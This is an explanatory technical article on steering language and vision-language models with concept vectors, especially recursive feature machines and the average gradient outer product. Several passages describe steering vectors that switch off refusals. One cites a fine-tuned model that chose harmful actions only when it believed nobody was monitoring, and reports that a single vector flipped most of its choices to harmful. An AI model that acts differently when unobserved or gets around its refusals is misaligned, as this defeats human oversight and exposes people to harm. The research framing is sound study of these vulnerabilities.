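# Steering language and vision-language models with gradient-derived concept vectors, and the vulnerabilities this reveals

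## Concepts as directions inside a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers, transform those numbers repeatedly, and convert the result into a prediction of the next word. Steering changes what a model writes by altering the numbers partway through this process. A researcher picks a concept, such as Spanish, dishonesty, or fear of marriage, and finds a direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds to it, called a concept vector. The researcher then shifts the numbers along that direction while the model generates its answer.

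In February 2026, *Science* published a method for finding concept vectors by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin. The method uses a small predictor called a recursive feature machine, whose gradients (the rates at which its output changes as its inputs change) are used to find a concept's direction. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) described a first version a year earlier. The method matters for safety because the same operation that makes a model write in Spanish can also stop it from refusing harmful requests.

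### Tokens, blocks and activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer replaces each token with a list of $k$ numbers, so that a prompt of $T$ tokens becomes a table with $T$ rows and $k$ columns. The table then passes through a stack of processing stages called blocks. Beaglehole and colleagues write the whole computation in one chain:

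$$A_1 = E(X), \qquad A_\ell = B_\ell(A_{\ell-1}) \ \text{ for } \ell = 2,\dots,L, \qquad f(X) = R(A_L)$$

$X$ is the tokenised prompt, $E$ the embedding layer, $B_\ell$ a block, and $R$ a readout layer that turns the last table into a probability for every possible next token. The model draws one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each row of $A_\ell$ is an activation, the list of numbers the model holds for one token after a given block. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), that list has 5,376 entries, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in many steering experiments, has 32 blocks.

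Each block has two parts. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's row, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each row separately. Both parts add their results to the row instead of overwriting it, so researchers call the running total from the first block to the last the "residual stream". An experimenter can add a vector to this total in the same way that a block adds its output.

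Information moves only forward along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model can't tell which sense is meant because the words that distinguish them come later. Methods for finding concept vectors therefore usually take the activation at the last token of a prompt, or at one close to it, where it can carry information from the whole prompt.

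A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An image encoder converts patches of the picture into embeddings of the same length as those of text tokens, and the blocks process both kinds together. In the three models that *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) covers, an image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 token embeddings, one for each 28-by-28 patch. Steering also works on these models without modification. The paper derives vectors for six colours from synthetic images and adds them while the models process 60 real images. With the most stable extraction method, each model named the injected colour at least 84.7% of the time.

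### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, sort the ways of controlling a finished model by what each one alters. Prompting alters the input text. Fine-tuning alters the weights, the model's billions of learned parameters, through further training. Steering leaves both alone and alters the activations while the model runs:

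$$\tilde A_{\ell,i} = A_{\ell,i} + \varepsilon\, c_\ell$$

The formula applies to every token $i$ and to each block $\ell$ that the experimenter chooses to steer. The concept vector $c_\ell$ has length one, and the control coefficient $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the vector steers the model; a negative value steers it away from the concept. When the experimenter stops adding the vector, the model behaves exactly as it did before. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which anyone can get for an open-weight model but only the operator can get for a closed commercial one.

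The right coefficient depends on the model and has to be found by trial. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used values between 0.55 and 1 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 15 and 21 for Qwen2.5 32B. They chose each range so that its lowest value visibly changed the answer and its highest produced broken or incoherent text.

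Turner and colleagues use a thought experiment to suggest that steering might work where prompting fails. A model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians would rate eloquent mathematical prose as improbable, so perhaps no prompt would bring it out, but adding a vector for eloquence might. However, prompting did better in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. A judge model (a language model that scores the outputs of another) rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. On the combined score, prompting averaged 0.894, a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA 0.615, and the best of the older vector methods 0.239. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is true, but it matters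 little to a user who only wants the output. The case for steering is strongest where training has taught the model to decline the instruction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering assumes that a concept has a direction along which a model's activations can be pushed. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and how far an activation lies along a direction indicates how strongly that concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation lies far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" at once.

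The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word embeddings, where the vector from "queen" to "king" roughly equals the vector from "woman" to "man". How often this pattern held depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one.

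The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every concept a network uses. Days of the week and months of the year lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in several other models. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so adding the same vector cannot move every day to the next. The weaker claim that the hypothesis holds for some concepts has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) is similarly critical, describing the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

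Lee and colleagues propose limiting each claim to one model, one location inside it, one concept and one set of data. A study of a small network trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of concept matters. Linear probes (simple predictors fitted to activations) first trained to distinguish black discs from white ones reached 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers used the labels "my disc" and "your disc" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The network represented the board linearly, but in terms of whose disc was on a square rather than its colour.

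The survey also distinguishes between whether a concept can be read from the activations and whether the rest of the network uses that information, which papers often conflate. A successful probe shows only the first. Testing the second requires intervening and observing the output, as steering does. Even so, success with strong steering is weaker evidence than it may seem, since the model might be responding through a pathway it rarely uses without steering.

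### Finding a direction from labelled examples

Targeted methods begin with a named concept and two sets of prompts. In the set-up of Davarmanesh and colleagues, 400 general statements ("Life is what you make of it") each come with a request for the model's thoughts. Half of the prompts also open with a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". The experimenter runs all the prompts through the model and records one activation $a_i$ per prompt at a given block, with a label $y_i$ of 1 if the prompt had the prefix and 0 if not. The experimenter then finds a direction $v$ that separates the two groups of activations, and repeats this for every block. In this set-up, each method below ends by scaling $v$ to length one and choosing its sign so that larger projections go with the label 1.

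Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the sizes of the two sets:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{y_i=1} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{y_i=0} a_i$$

Principal component analysis pairs each example of the concept with a counterexample, takes the differences, and looks for the direction along which they spread most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_j (u^\top d_j)^2, \qquad d_j = \pm\,(a_j^{+} - a_j^{-})$$

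The sign in front of each difference is random because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first. Without the random signs, that step would remove the part all the differences share, which is the concept.

Linear regression predicts the label as a weighted sum of the activation's entries and takes the weights as the direction, with a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps them small:

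$$v = \arg\min_{w} \sum_i (y_i - w^\top a_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Logistic regression does the same for a probability, passing the weighted sum through the curve $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, usually with a similar penalty:

$$v = \arg\min_{w} \; -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log s(w^\top a_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1 - s(w^\top a_i)) \,\big]$$

Difference in means and principal component analysis, as written, need yes-or-no labels. Linear regression also accepts graded labels, such as the star rating of a product review. The recursive feature machine is also a targeted method, but it fits a nonlinear predictor instead of a weighted sum.

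The four recipes give different vectors, and the vectors differ most in how well they steer. In the *AxBench* tests, a logistic probe and difference in means detected concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. AUROC is the chance of ranking a text with the concept above one without it. When used for steering, the probe's vector scored 0.098 and the difference-in-means vector scored 0.239. Jørgensen and Hansen, citing a 2014 result by Haufe and colleagues, note that the weights that best detect a signal need not point in the signal's direction.

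Suppose a concept raises the first number in an activation, and the first and second numbers share some background noise. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so it gives weight to a number unrelated to the concept. Adding the detector's weights to an activation would therefore change the second number unnecessarily. Adding the difference in means, computed from enough examples, would change only the first.

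The amount of data also matters, because a vector computed from few examples can detect a concept fairly well even though another sample would give a different direction. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed difference-in-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts. A language model wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair. Vectors computed from only 8 stories a side sorted unseen stories fairly well (median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model), but two vectors from separate samples of 8 had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 128 stories, the similarity rose above 0.9.

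The full vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues reached average steering scores between 1.18 and 1.27 on a 0-to-2 scale adapted from *AxBench*, several times what Wu and colleagues recorded for the same formula with 144 training examples per concept. The scores are not directly comparable, because Scherbakov and colleagues used different concepts, a different judge, and test prompts that already touched on the concept's theme. Still, the gap is a reason to distrust any ranking of methods based on a single set-up.

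### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods need someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round: it learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and people or other models work out afterwards what each one stands for. An encoder maps an activation $x$ to a much longer list $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

$$z = g(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{minimising } \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

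The function $g$ sets small values to zero, and the last term counts the nonzero entries of $z$, so training favours reconstructing each activation from a few nonzero entries, called features. The rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the candidate concept directions.

Such a dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but the one concept an experimenter wants may be missing or misleadingly labelled. In the *AxBench* tests, sparse autoencoders scored 0.165 for steering, below difference in means. Jørgensen and Hansen argued in May 2026 that this was largely because of the labels. When they matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, steering scored close to LoRA, though still below prompting. Their fix reintroduces labelled data, which makes the two approaches less distinct.

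### Early history

Earlier steering work used models that have long since been superseded. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues built the Plug and Play Language Model, which used a separate classifier to shift a model's activations towards an attribute. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by gradient descent, running a separate search for each vector. Turner and colleagues removed the need for a search in 2023. Their method, activation addition, subtracts the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and adds the result to the residual stream. A similar vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. Later that year Zou and colleagues grouped such techniques under the name representation engineering and applied them to honesty, morality and power-seeking. The best-known demonstration came in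 2024, when Anthropic researchers found a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the feature's activation, the model mentioned the bridge more often in its answers.

### Four questions for the evidence

Experimenters usually use another language model to judge whether adding the vector changes the output, often only after they have tried several coefficients and kept the best result.

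Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering steadily lowered the instruction-following score, whichever vector method they used, so we should expect steering to do some unintended damage until an experiment shows otherwise.

Does the gradient-based method beat the four simpler ones when all of them get the same data, the same tokens and the same tuning?

A vector that switches off refusals shows what a person with access to a model's activations can do. Conclusions about how safely the model behaves for everyone else require further argument.

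## How a recursive feature machine finds a concept vector

A recursive feature machine starts from the same labelled prompts and activations as the simpler targeted methods, but fits a curved function to them. It gets the concept vector from the function's slopes, because a curved function has no single set of weights that could serve as the vector.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin introduced the algorithm in *Science* in 2024, alongside an account of how neural networks learn features. Beaglehole and colleagues applied it to language models a year later. The formulas below follow the first version of their paper, from February 2025, with a few letters changed so that none has two meanings.

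### From prompts to activations

Suppose the concept is fear of marriage, and the data are the 400 prompts of Davarmanesh and colleagues, 200 with the prefix about marriage and 200 without it. At each block, the prompts give $n = 400$ pairs $(a_i, y_i)$, where $a_i$ is an activation with $k$ entries and $y_i$ is its label, 1 or 0. The model doesn't need to generate answers to the prompts. Each block can have its own probe and concept vector, so a model with 32 blocks can have 32 of each.

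The labels describe the prompts rather than the model's responses, so the probe can pick up any difference between the two sets of prompts. Prompts with the prefix are longer and ask the model to play a role, so a vector from this data may partly represent role-playing in general as well as fear. Asking the model to play a neutral role in the other 200 prompts would reduce this problem.

Beaglehole and colleagues controlled this more tightly for some concepts. To separate the physicist Isaac Newton from the American football player Cam Newton, they took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles. Before every sentence they put the same question, asking whether the following fact was about Isaac Newton, so only the sentence differed between the two sets. They also report that real text sometimes worked better than synthetic examples. Unlike principal component analysis, a recursive feature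 machine doesn't need matched pairs of examples.

### Fitting the probe

The probe is a kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of an activation by comparing it with every activation in the training set. A function called a kernel measures how similar two activations are. Beaglehole and colleagues use the Laplace kernel with a weighted distance:

$$K_M(a, a') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_M(a,a')}{b}\right), \qquad d_M(a,a') = \sqrt{(a-a')^\top M\,(a-a')}$$

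Here $a$ and $a'$ are two activations, and $K_M$ equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly it falls. The $k \times k$ matrix $M$ sets how much a difference in each direction counts towards the distance. In the first round $M$ is the identity matrix $I$, so $d_M$ is the straight-line distance.

The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities:

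$$f(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\, K_M(a, a_j), \qquad \alpha = (\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

$\mathbf{K}$ is the $n \times n$ table of similarities between training activations, $y$ is the column of labels, and $\alpha$ holds one coefficient per training prompt. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients small so that the probe doesn't fit all the noise in the training set. The main text of the first version leaves $\lambda$ out of the formula, but the pseudocode in its appendix includes it.

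Suppose activations have two entries and there are two training prompts. The prompt with the prefix has activation $(1, 0)$, and the one without it has activation $(0, 0)$. With $M = I$ and $b = 1$, the similarity between these activations is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. If $\lambda = 0$, the coefficients are 1.157 and −0.425, and the probe returns exactly 1 at the first point, exactly 0 at the second, and 0.44 halfway between them. If $\lambda = 1$, the coefficients shrink to 0.518 and −0.095, and the predictions at the two training points become 0.48 and 0.10.

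For the real probes, Beaglehole and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training prompts, up to 256, and used them to choose among six bandwidths from 0.2 to 1,000 and five penalties from 0.001 to 10. They left out the constant term usual in a regression because they found that including it made the vectors worse for steering, though they give no figures. Without it, the probe's prediction fades to zero far from all the training activations. The slopes fade as well, so the method describes little beyond the neighbourhood of the training prompts.

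### The average gradient outer product

The gradient of the probe, $\nabla f(a)$, has $k$ entries. Each entry gives the rate at which the prediction rises as the corresponding number in the activation increases. For the Laplace kernel, differentiating the formula for $f$ gives

$$\nabla f(a) = M \sum_{j} \frac{\alpha_j}{b}\, K_M(a, a_j)\, \frac{a_j - a}{d_M(a, a_j)}$$

Before multiplication by $M$, each training activation contributes a vector that points from $a$ towards that activation if its coefficient is positive, and away from it if negative. The kernel gives nearby activations more weight. When $a$ is itself a training activation, the sum omits that activation's term, because the kernel has a sharp peak there and its gradient is undefined. In the two-prompt example with $\lambda = 0$, the gradient is $(0.157, 0)$ at the prompt with the prefix and $(0.425, 0)$ at the one without it.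 Both gradients point from the neutral prompt towards the fearful one.

These gradients measure how the probe's output changes with the activations. Training or fine-tuning a language model requires gradients that measure how the model's error changes with its weights, and computing those means working backwards through the blocks. A recursive feature machine doesn't need this backward computation because, once the language model has run, it uses only the recorded activations and their labels.

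A probe's gradient therefore gives the direction in which moving an activation raises the probe's score for fear of marriage. It doesn't show whether the language model would then write like a fearful person.

The gradient varies from one activation to the next, so the method has to combine $n$ gradients into one direction. It does so with the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(a_i)\, \nabla f(a_i)^\top$$

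The outer product of a gradient with itself is a $k \times k$ table containing the product of every pair of its entries. $G$ is the average of these tables over the training activations. For any direction $u$ of length one,

$$u^\top G\, u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\nabla f(a_i)\cdot u\big)^2$$

The right-hand side is the average squared slope of the probe along $u$, which measures how strongly the probe's prediction changes in that direction around the training prompts. It is largest when $u$ is the top eigenvector of $G$. An eigenvector is a direction $v$ that the matrix stretches without turning, so that $Gv = \mu v$, and the top eigenvector is the one with the largest stretching factor $\mu$, called its eigenvalue.

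For a linear probe, the AGOP adds nothing. Take $f(a) = 3a_1 + 4a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two entries of the activation. The gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere, so

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top eigenvector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with eigenvalue 25. This is the weight vector $(3, 4)$ divided by its length of 5. Linear regression would have given the same direction directly, so any advantage the recursive feature machine has over it must come from fitting a curved function.

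Now suppose the probe is curved, and its gradients at four training activations are $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(2, 0)$. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top eigenvector is $(1, 0)$. The prediction rises with the first entry at all four activations. It rises with the second entry at one activation and falls as that entry rises at another, so the off-diagonal products cancel. The second entry still gets some weight on the diagonal because the prediction depends on it. The plain average of the gradients, $(1.5, 0)$, points the same way, so this simpler calculation would again have given the same vector.

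Because the AGOP squares the slopes, steep ones count for more, and its top eigenvector can point in a different direction from the average gradient. For example, one gradient of $(2, 0)$ and three of $(0, 1)$ have an average of $(0.5, 0.75)$, in which the second entry is larger. Their AGOP has 1 and 0.75 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is $(1, 0)$, the direction of the one steep gradient.

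A small change in the gradients can also change the top eigenvector completely. If the steep gradient had been $(1.7, 0)$, the diagonal entries would have been 0.72 and 0.75, and the top eigenvector would have been $(0, 1)$. A concept vector is reliable only when its eigenvalue is clearly larger than the next one.

Opposite gradients cause a more serious problem for steering. Gradients of $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$ average to zero, but their AGOP is

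$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The function $f(a) = a_1^2$ has these gradients at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Suppose the first entry ran from dread of marriage at −1 to delight in it at 1, and the concept was having strong feelings about marriage. The concept would be present at both ends and absent in the middle. The AGOP identifies the first entry as relevant, and a curved detector could use it, but there is no consistent way to steer along it. Adding $(1, 0)$ removes the strong feelings when the first entry is −1, because it moves the entry to 0, but creates them when the entry starts at 0.

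Beaglehole and colleagues describe the AGOP as the covariance of the gradients. Calculating a covariance normally involves subtracting the average first, but calculating the AGOP doesn't. For the linear probe above, subtracting the average gradient would leave a matrix of zeros, which gives no direction.

### Repeating the fit

So far the probe has used ordinary distance, in which every direction counts equally. The recursive step replaces $M$ with the AGOP and fits the probe again:

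$$M_0 = I, \qquad M_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_t(a_i)\,\nabla f_t(a_i)^\top$$

where $f_t$ is the probe fitted with $M_t$. Suppose the first round produced the matrix with 2.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal. With $b = 1$, two activations one unit apart used to have a similarity of 0.37 whichever way they differed. Now a difference of one unit in the first entry gives a similarity of 0.21, while the same difference in the second entry gives 0.49. The next probe distinguishes more sharply between activations that differ in the direction that mattered before, and less sharply between those that differ elsewhere.

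One can get the same similarities by multiplying every activation by the square root of $M$, which stretches the data, and then using ordinary distance. The pseudocode in the first version does this.

Repeating the update concentrates the matrix on a few directions because every gradient is $M_t$ times a sum. The new matrix therefore has the form $M_{t+1} = M_t B_t M_t$, where $B_t$ is the average outer product of those sums. If $M_t$ is diagonal with entries 2.5 and 0.5, and the diagonal entries of $B_t$ are equal, the ratio between the two diagonal entries of the matrix grows from 5 to 25 in one round.

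Under the same formula, a direction whose weight reaches zero stays at zero in every later round. In the two-prompt example, the first round gives a matrix with 0.103 and 0 on its diagonal, so the second entry has no effect in later rounds. In real models, most directions drop out this way. Each Gemma 3 27B activation has 5,376 entries, but 400 prompts supply only 400 gradients, so the AGOP gives zero weight to nearly 5,000 mutually perpendicular directions. Little is lost at this stage, because the training activations don't differ in these directions.

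Beaglehole and colleagues ran eight rounds at each block. In the main text of the paper's first version, the concept vector comes from the last matrix, $M_\tau$ after $\tau$ rounds, but the pseudocode returns the matrix before it, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between them.

Beaglehole and colleagues expect the method to help when the labels depend nonlinearly on a few directions, and when they depend on more than one direction, which a single set of linear weights cannot capture. Only the first case is relevant to ordinary steering, because they add only the top eigenvector of the final matrix to steer towards a concept, although a detector can use several.

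### Choosing the sign

An eigenvector has no inherent sign. If $Gv = \mu v$, then $G(-v) = \mu(-v)$, so a computer may return either $v$ or $-v$. The sign makes no difference to a detector, but it matters for steering because one sign pushes the model towards fear of marriage and the other pushes it away.

The labels decide. The experimenter projects each training activation onto $v$ to get a number $p_i = a_i \cdot v$, and computes the correlation between these numbers and the labels:

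$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}, \qquad c = \operatorname{sign}(\rho)\, v$$

The bars denote averages over the training prompts. If activations from the fearful prompts tend to lie further along $v$, $\rho$ is positive and $v$ keeps its sign; otherwise the sign flips. The result $c$, scaled to length one, is the concept vector for that block.

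This rule can fail in the example of strong feelings about marriage. If the training activations have first entries of −1, 0 and 1, with labels 1, 0 and 1, the correlation between the labels and the projections onto $v = (1, 0)$ is exactly zero, so the rule can't choose a sign. With real data the correlation would almost never be exactly zero, and the rule would return a sign even when the labels barely supported it. A correlation close to zero is therefore a warning that a block's vector may be useful for detection but not for steering.

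### Graded labels

Kernel ridge regression predicts a number, so the labels don't have to be 0 and 1. To find a direction for sentiment, Beaglehole and colleagues asked the model to rate Amazon appliance reviews out of five, recorded the activations, and used the reviewer's own star rating as the label. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Linear regression can use such labels too.

When there are more than two unordered categories, each label is a list with a 1 for the correct category and 0s elsewhere. The probe then has one output per category, and the method averages the AGOPs of these outputs.

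Davarmanesh and colleagues replace the yes-or-no labels with graded ones even for concepts such as fear of marriage. Their reasoning is that a prefix doesn't affect every prompt equally. Telling a model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage should change its reaction to a statement about weddings more than its reaction to one about the colour of the sky, but yes-or-no labels give both prompts a 1. The graded label measures how much attention the chosen token pays to the prefix:

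$$y_i = \begin{cases} \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} W_{t,j}(i) & \text{if prompt } i \text{ has the prefix} \\ 0 & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

$W_{t,j}(i)$ is the attention weight at that block from token $t$ to token $j$ of prompt $i$, where $t$ is the token whose activation the experimenter records. The attention weights from token $t$ add up to 1, so the label is the share of its attention that goes to the prefix. If that share is 0.6 for the statement about weddings and 0.1 for the one about the sky, the probe learns to predict those values.

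Attention to the prefix is only a rough guide to how strongly the prefix has taken effect, because information from the prefix can also reach the token indirectly, through words in between that received it at an earlier block. The fear may therefore still be present when the share of attention is low.

### Adding the vector

To steer the model, the experimenter adds the control coefficient times the concept vector, $\varepsilon\, c_\ell$, to each activation $A_{\ell,i}$ while the model answers a new prompt that has no prefix about marriage. If the activation is $(1, 2)$, the concept vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the coefficient is 0.5, the new activation is

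$$(1, 2) + 0.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 2.4)$$

Its projection onto the concept vector rises from 2.2 to 2.7, an increase equal to the coefficient. A coefficient of −0.5 would instead give $(0.7, 1.6)$ and move the model away from fear of marriage.

Adding the vector at every token, including those of the user's prompt, is optional. Scherbakov and colleagues add their vectors only at the tokens of the model's response. Davarmanesh and colleagues steer blocks 2 to 32 of Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first block because including it made the coefficient hard to tune.

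The additions build up because each block receives the altered activations of the previous block and passes them on through the residual stream. If the blocks did not react to the change, a coefficient of 0.6 at all 31 blocks would shift the final activation by 18.6 if the concept vectors were identical, but by only 3.3 if they were all perpendicular. The real effect also depends on how each block responds to the altered input, which is one reason nobody can calculate the right coefficient in advance.

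Another reason is that activations differ in size between models. Beaglehole and colleagues tried coefficients between 0.2 and 0.7 to make Llama 3.1 8B switch language, and between 4 and 9 for Gemma 2 9B. Scherbakov and colleagues make such values easier to compare by multiplying the vector by the average length of the activations at that block:

$$\tilde A_{\ell,i} = A_{\ell,i} + \beta\, \bar n_\ell\, c_\ell$$

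Here $\bar n_\ell$ is the average length and $\beta$ is the new coefficient, for which they tested 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. A value of 0.1 means a shift a tenth as long as a typical activation, whatever the model. If papers reported strengths in this form, readers could tell whether one method needed a larger shift than another.

To steer towards two concepts at once, Beaglehole and colleagues replaced $c_\ell$ with a weighted sum of the concepts' vectors. In one example that combined poetic style with another concept, they weighted the vectors by 1.2 and 1.0 and then applied a coefficient of 0.4, so they added 0.48 times the first vector and 0.40 times the second at each block.

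### Vectors trained through the model

There is a more direct way to find a vector that changes a model's output, which is to search for one that does. The experimenter chooses a prompt $x$ and a target text $z$, such as a reply from someone who dreads marriage, and adjusts a vector $v$ until the target becomes likely:

$$v = \arg\min_{u} \; -\sum_{t} \log p_u(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

Here $p_u$ is the probability that the frozen language model gives to the next token $z_t$ when the experimenter adds $u$ to its activations, and $z_{<t}$ is the part of the target before that token. Finding the minimum takes repeated gradient steps, each of which requires working backwards from the output, through the later blocks, to the place where the vector enters. The search therefore uses the language model's own gradients and directly optimises the vector's effect on the output. Subramani and colleagues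 took this approach in 2022.

A steering vector can be optimized on a single training example, as the research post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes. One experiment used a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to choose harmful actions in fictional scenarios, but only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector came from a prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding it changed 93.4% of harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it changed 83.4% of harmful choices to harmless ones. A recursive feature machine would have needed labelled examples of both harmful and harmless choices, which someone looking for hidden misbehaviour may not have.

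A single example is also unreliable. The post describes 24 vectors, all used with the same settings, for making Gemma 2 2B answer requests it normally refuses. The best succeeded on 96.9% of test requests, but only three exceeded 70%.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, combine the two approaches. They keep the concept vector from the recursive feature machine but train the coefficient through the language model, so that it varies with the activation:

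$$\tilde A_{\ell,i} = A_{\ell,i} + \big(s_\ell \cdot [A_{\ell,i},\, 1]\big)\, c_\ell$$

The "sensing vector" $s_\ell$ has one more entry than the activation, for a constant. Its product with the activation is the coefficient for that token at that block. Training changes only the sensing vectors. It used ten prompts paired with desired answers for each of 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic and translation. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy rose from 73.8% with a fixed coefficient to 83.6%.

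The same experiments show why successful steering is weaker evidence about a direction when the steering method was trained through the model. Hsu and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random directions, which had nothing to do with the tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, these averaged 24.7% with a fixed coefficient and 63.1% with trained sensing vectors. Training had made almost any direction usable for steering. A fixed coefficient leaves much less room for this, so when a probe's vector steers well with one, we have better reason to think the direction itself is connected to the concept.

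Hsu and colleagues also tested whether directions trained through the model can detect concepts. They compared the vectors from the recursive feature machine with the directions learned by LoRA and by ReFT, a related method that trains a small change to the activations rather than the weights. Averaged over all blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, detection accuracy was 95.1% for the recursive feature machine, 71.9% for LoRA and 68.8% for ReFT, against 66.5% for a random direction. The recursive feature machine had an advantage, since its vectors came from data labelled for the concepts in the test, whereas the other two methods were trained only on desired answers. Still, the results show that a direction can change a model's output without being much use for detecting concepts in its activations.

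The approaches also need different data. A probe needs one label per prompt, which takes almost no work to assign when the experimenter added the prefix that determines it. Training through the model needs an answer to each prompt, written by a person or another model.

### Data and computing cost

UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the university's announcement of the *Science* paper, reports that the method needs fewer than 500 training samples and less than one minute on a single Nvidia A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. The 400 prompts for fear of marriage are within that limit. The first version of the paper reports using as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept.

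The procedure takes little compute. Each prompt passes through the language model once, and the model's weights never change. With 400 prompts, fitting a probe means solving a system of 400 equations, however many parameters the language model has. The largest object is the matrix $M$, which for Gemma 3 27B would have about 29 million entries per block, around a thousandth of the model's 27 billion parameters.

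The announcement doesn't name the model behind the one-minute figure, and a single A100 would struggle with the largest models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter, while an A100 has at most 80. The first version of the paper reports using two or three nodes with Nvidia's newer GH200 chips for Llama 3.3 70B.

The minute probably also excludes a thorough search for the control coefficient, which can take far longer than finding the vector because the model has to write answers at every strength tested. Hsu and colleagues measured an average search time of 3,910 seconds (about 65 minutes) per task for Llama 3.1 8B, and almost three hours for Llama 3.1 70B on a faster processor. Training their sensing vectors instead took 195 and 218 seconds, respectively. Someone who wants a single vector for fear of marriage can try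 a few coefficients by hand instead of running a full search. In an experiment on hundreds of concepts, generating and judging answers will probably take longer than finding the vectors.

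## Theory: why a vector learned by classification might also steer

The theory behind the average gradient outer product (AGOP) explains why a recursive feature machine finds directions that strongly affect its probe's output, but nobody can yet fully explain why those directions should also steer the language model.

### Gradient outer products in statistics

Statisticians developed gradient outer products to find out which combinations of many inputs an outcome depends on. They start from a multi-index model, in which the expected outcome depends on the input $x$ only through a few weighted sums:

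$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = g(Ux)$$

The matrix $U$ has one row for each weighted sum, and $g$ is a smooth function. By the chain rule, the gradient of $g(Ux)$ at any $x$ is $U^\top \nabla g(Ux)$, a combination of the rows of $U$. The eigenvectors of the AGOP with nonzero eigenvalues are therefore also combinations of those rows. For example, if the price of a house depended only on the total area of its two floors, $x_1 + x_2$, every gradient would be a multiple of $(1, 1)$, and so would the top eigenvector, even if price did not rise linearly with area.

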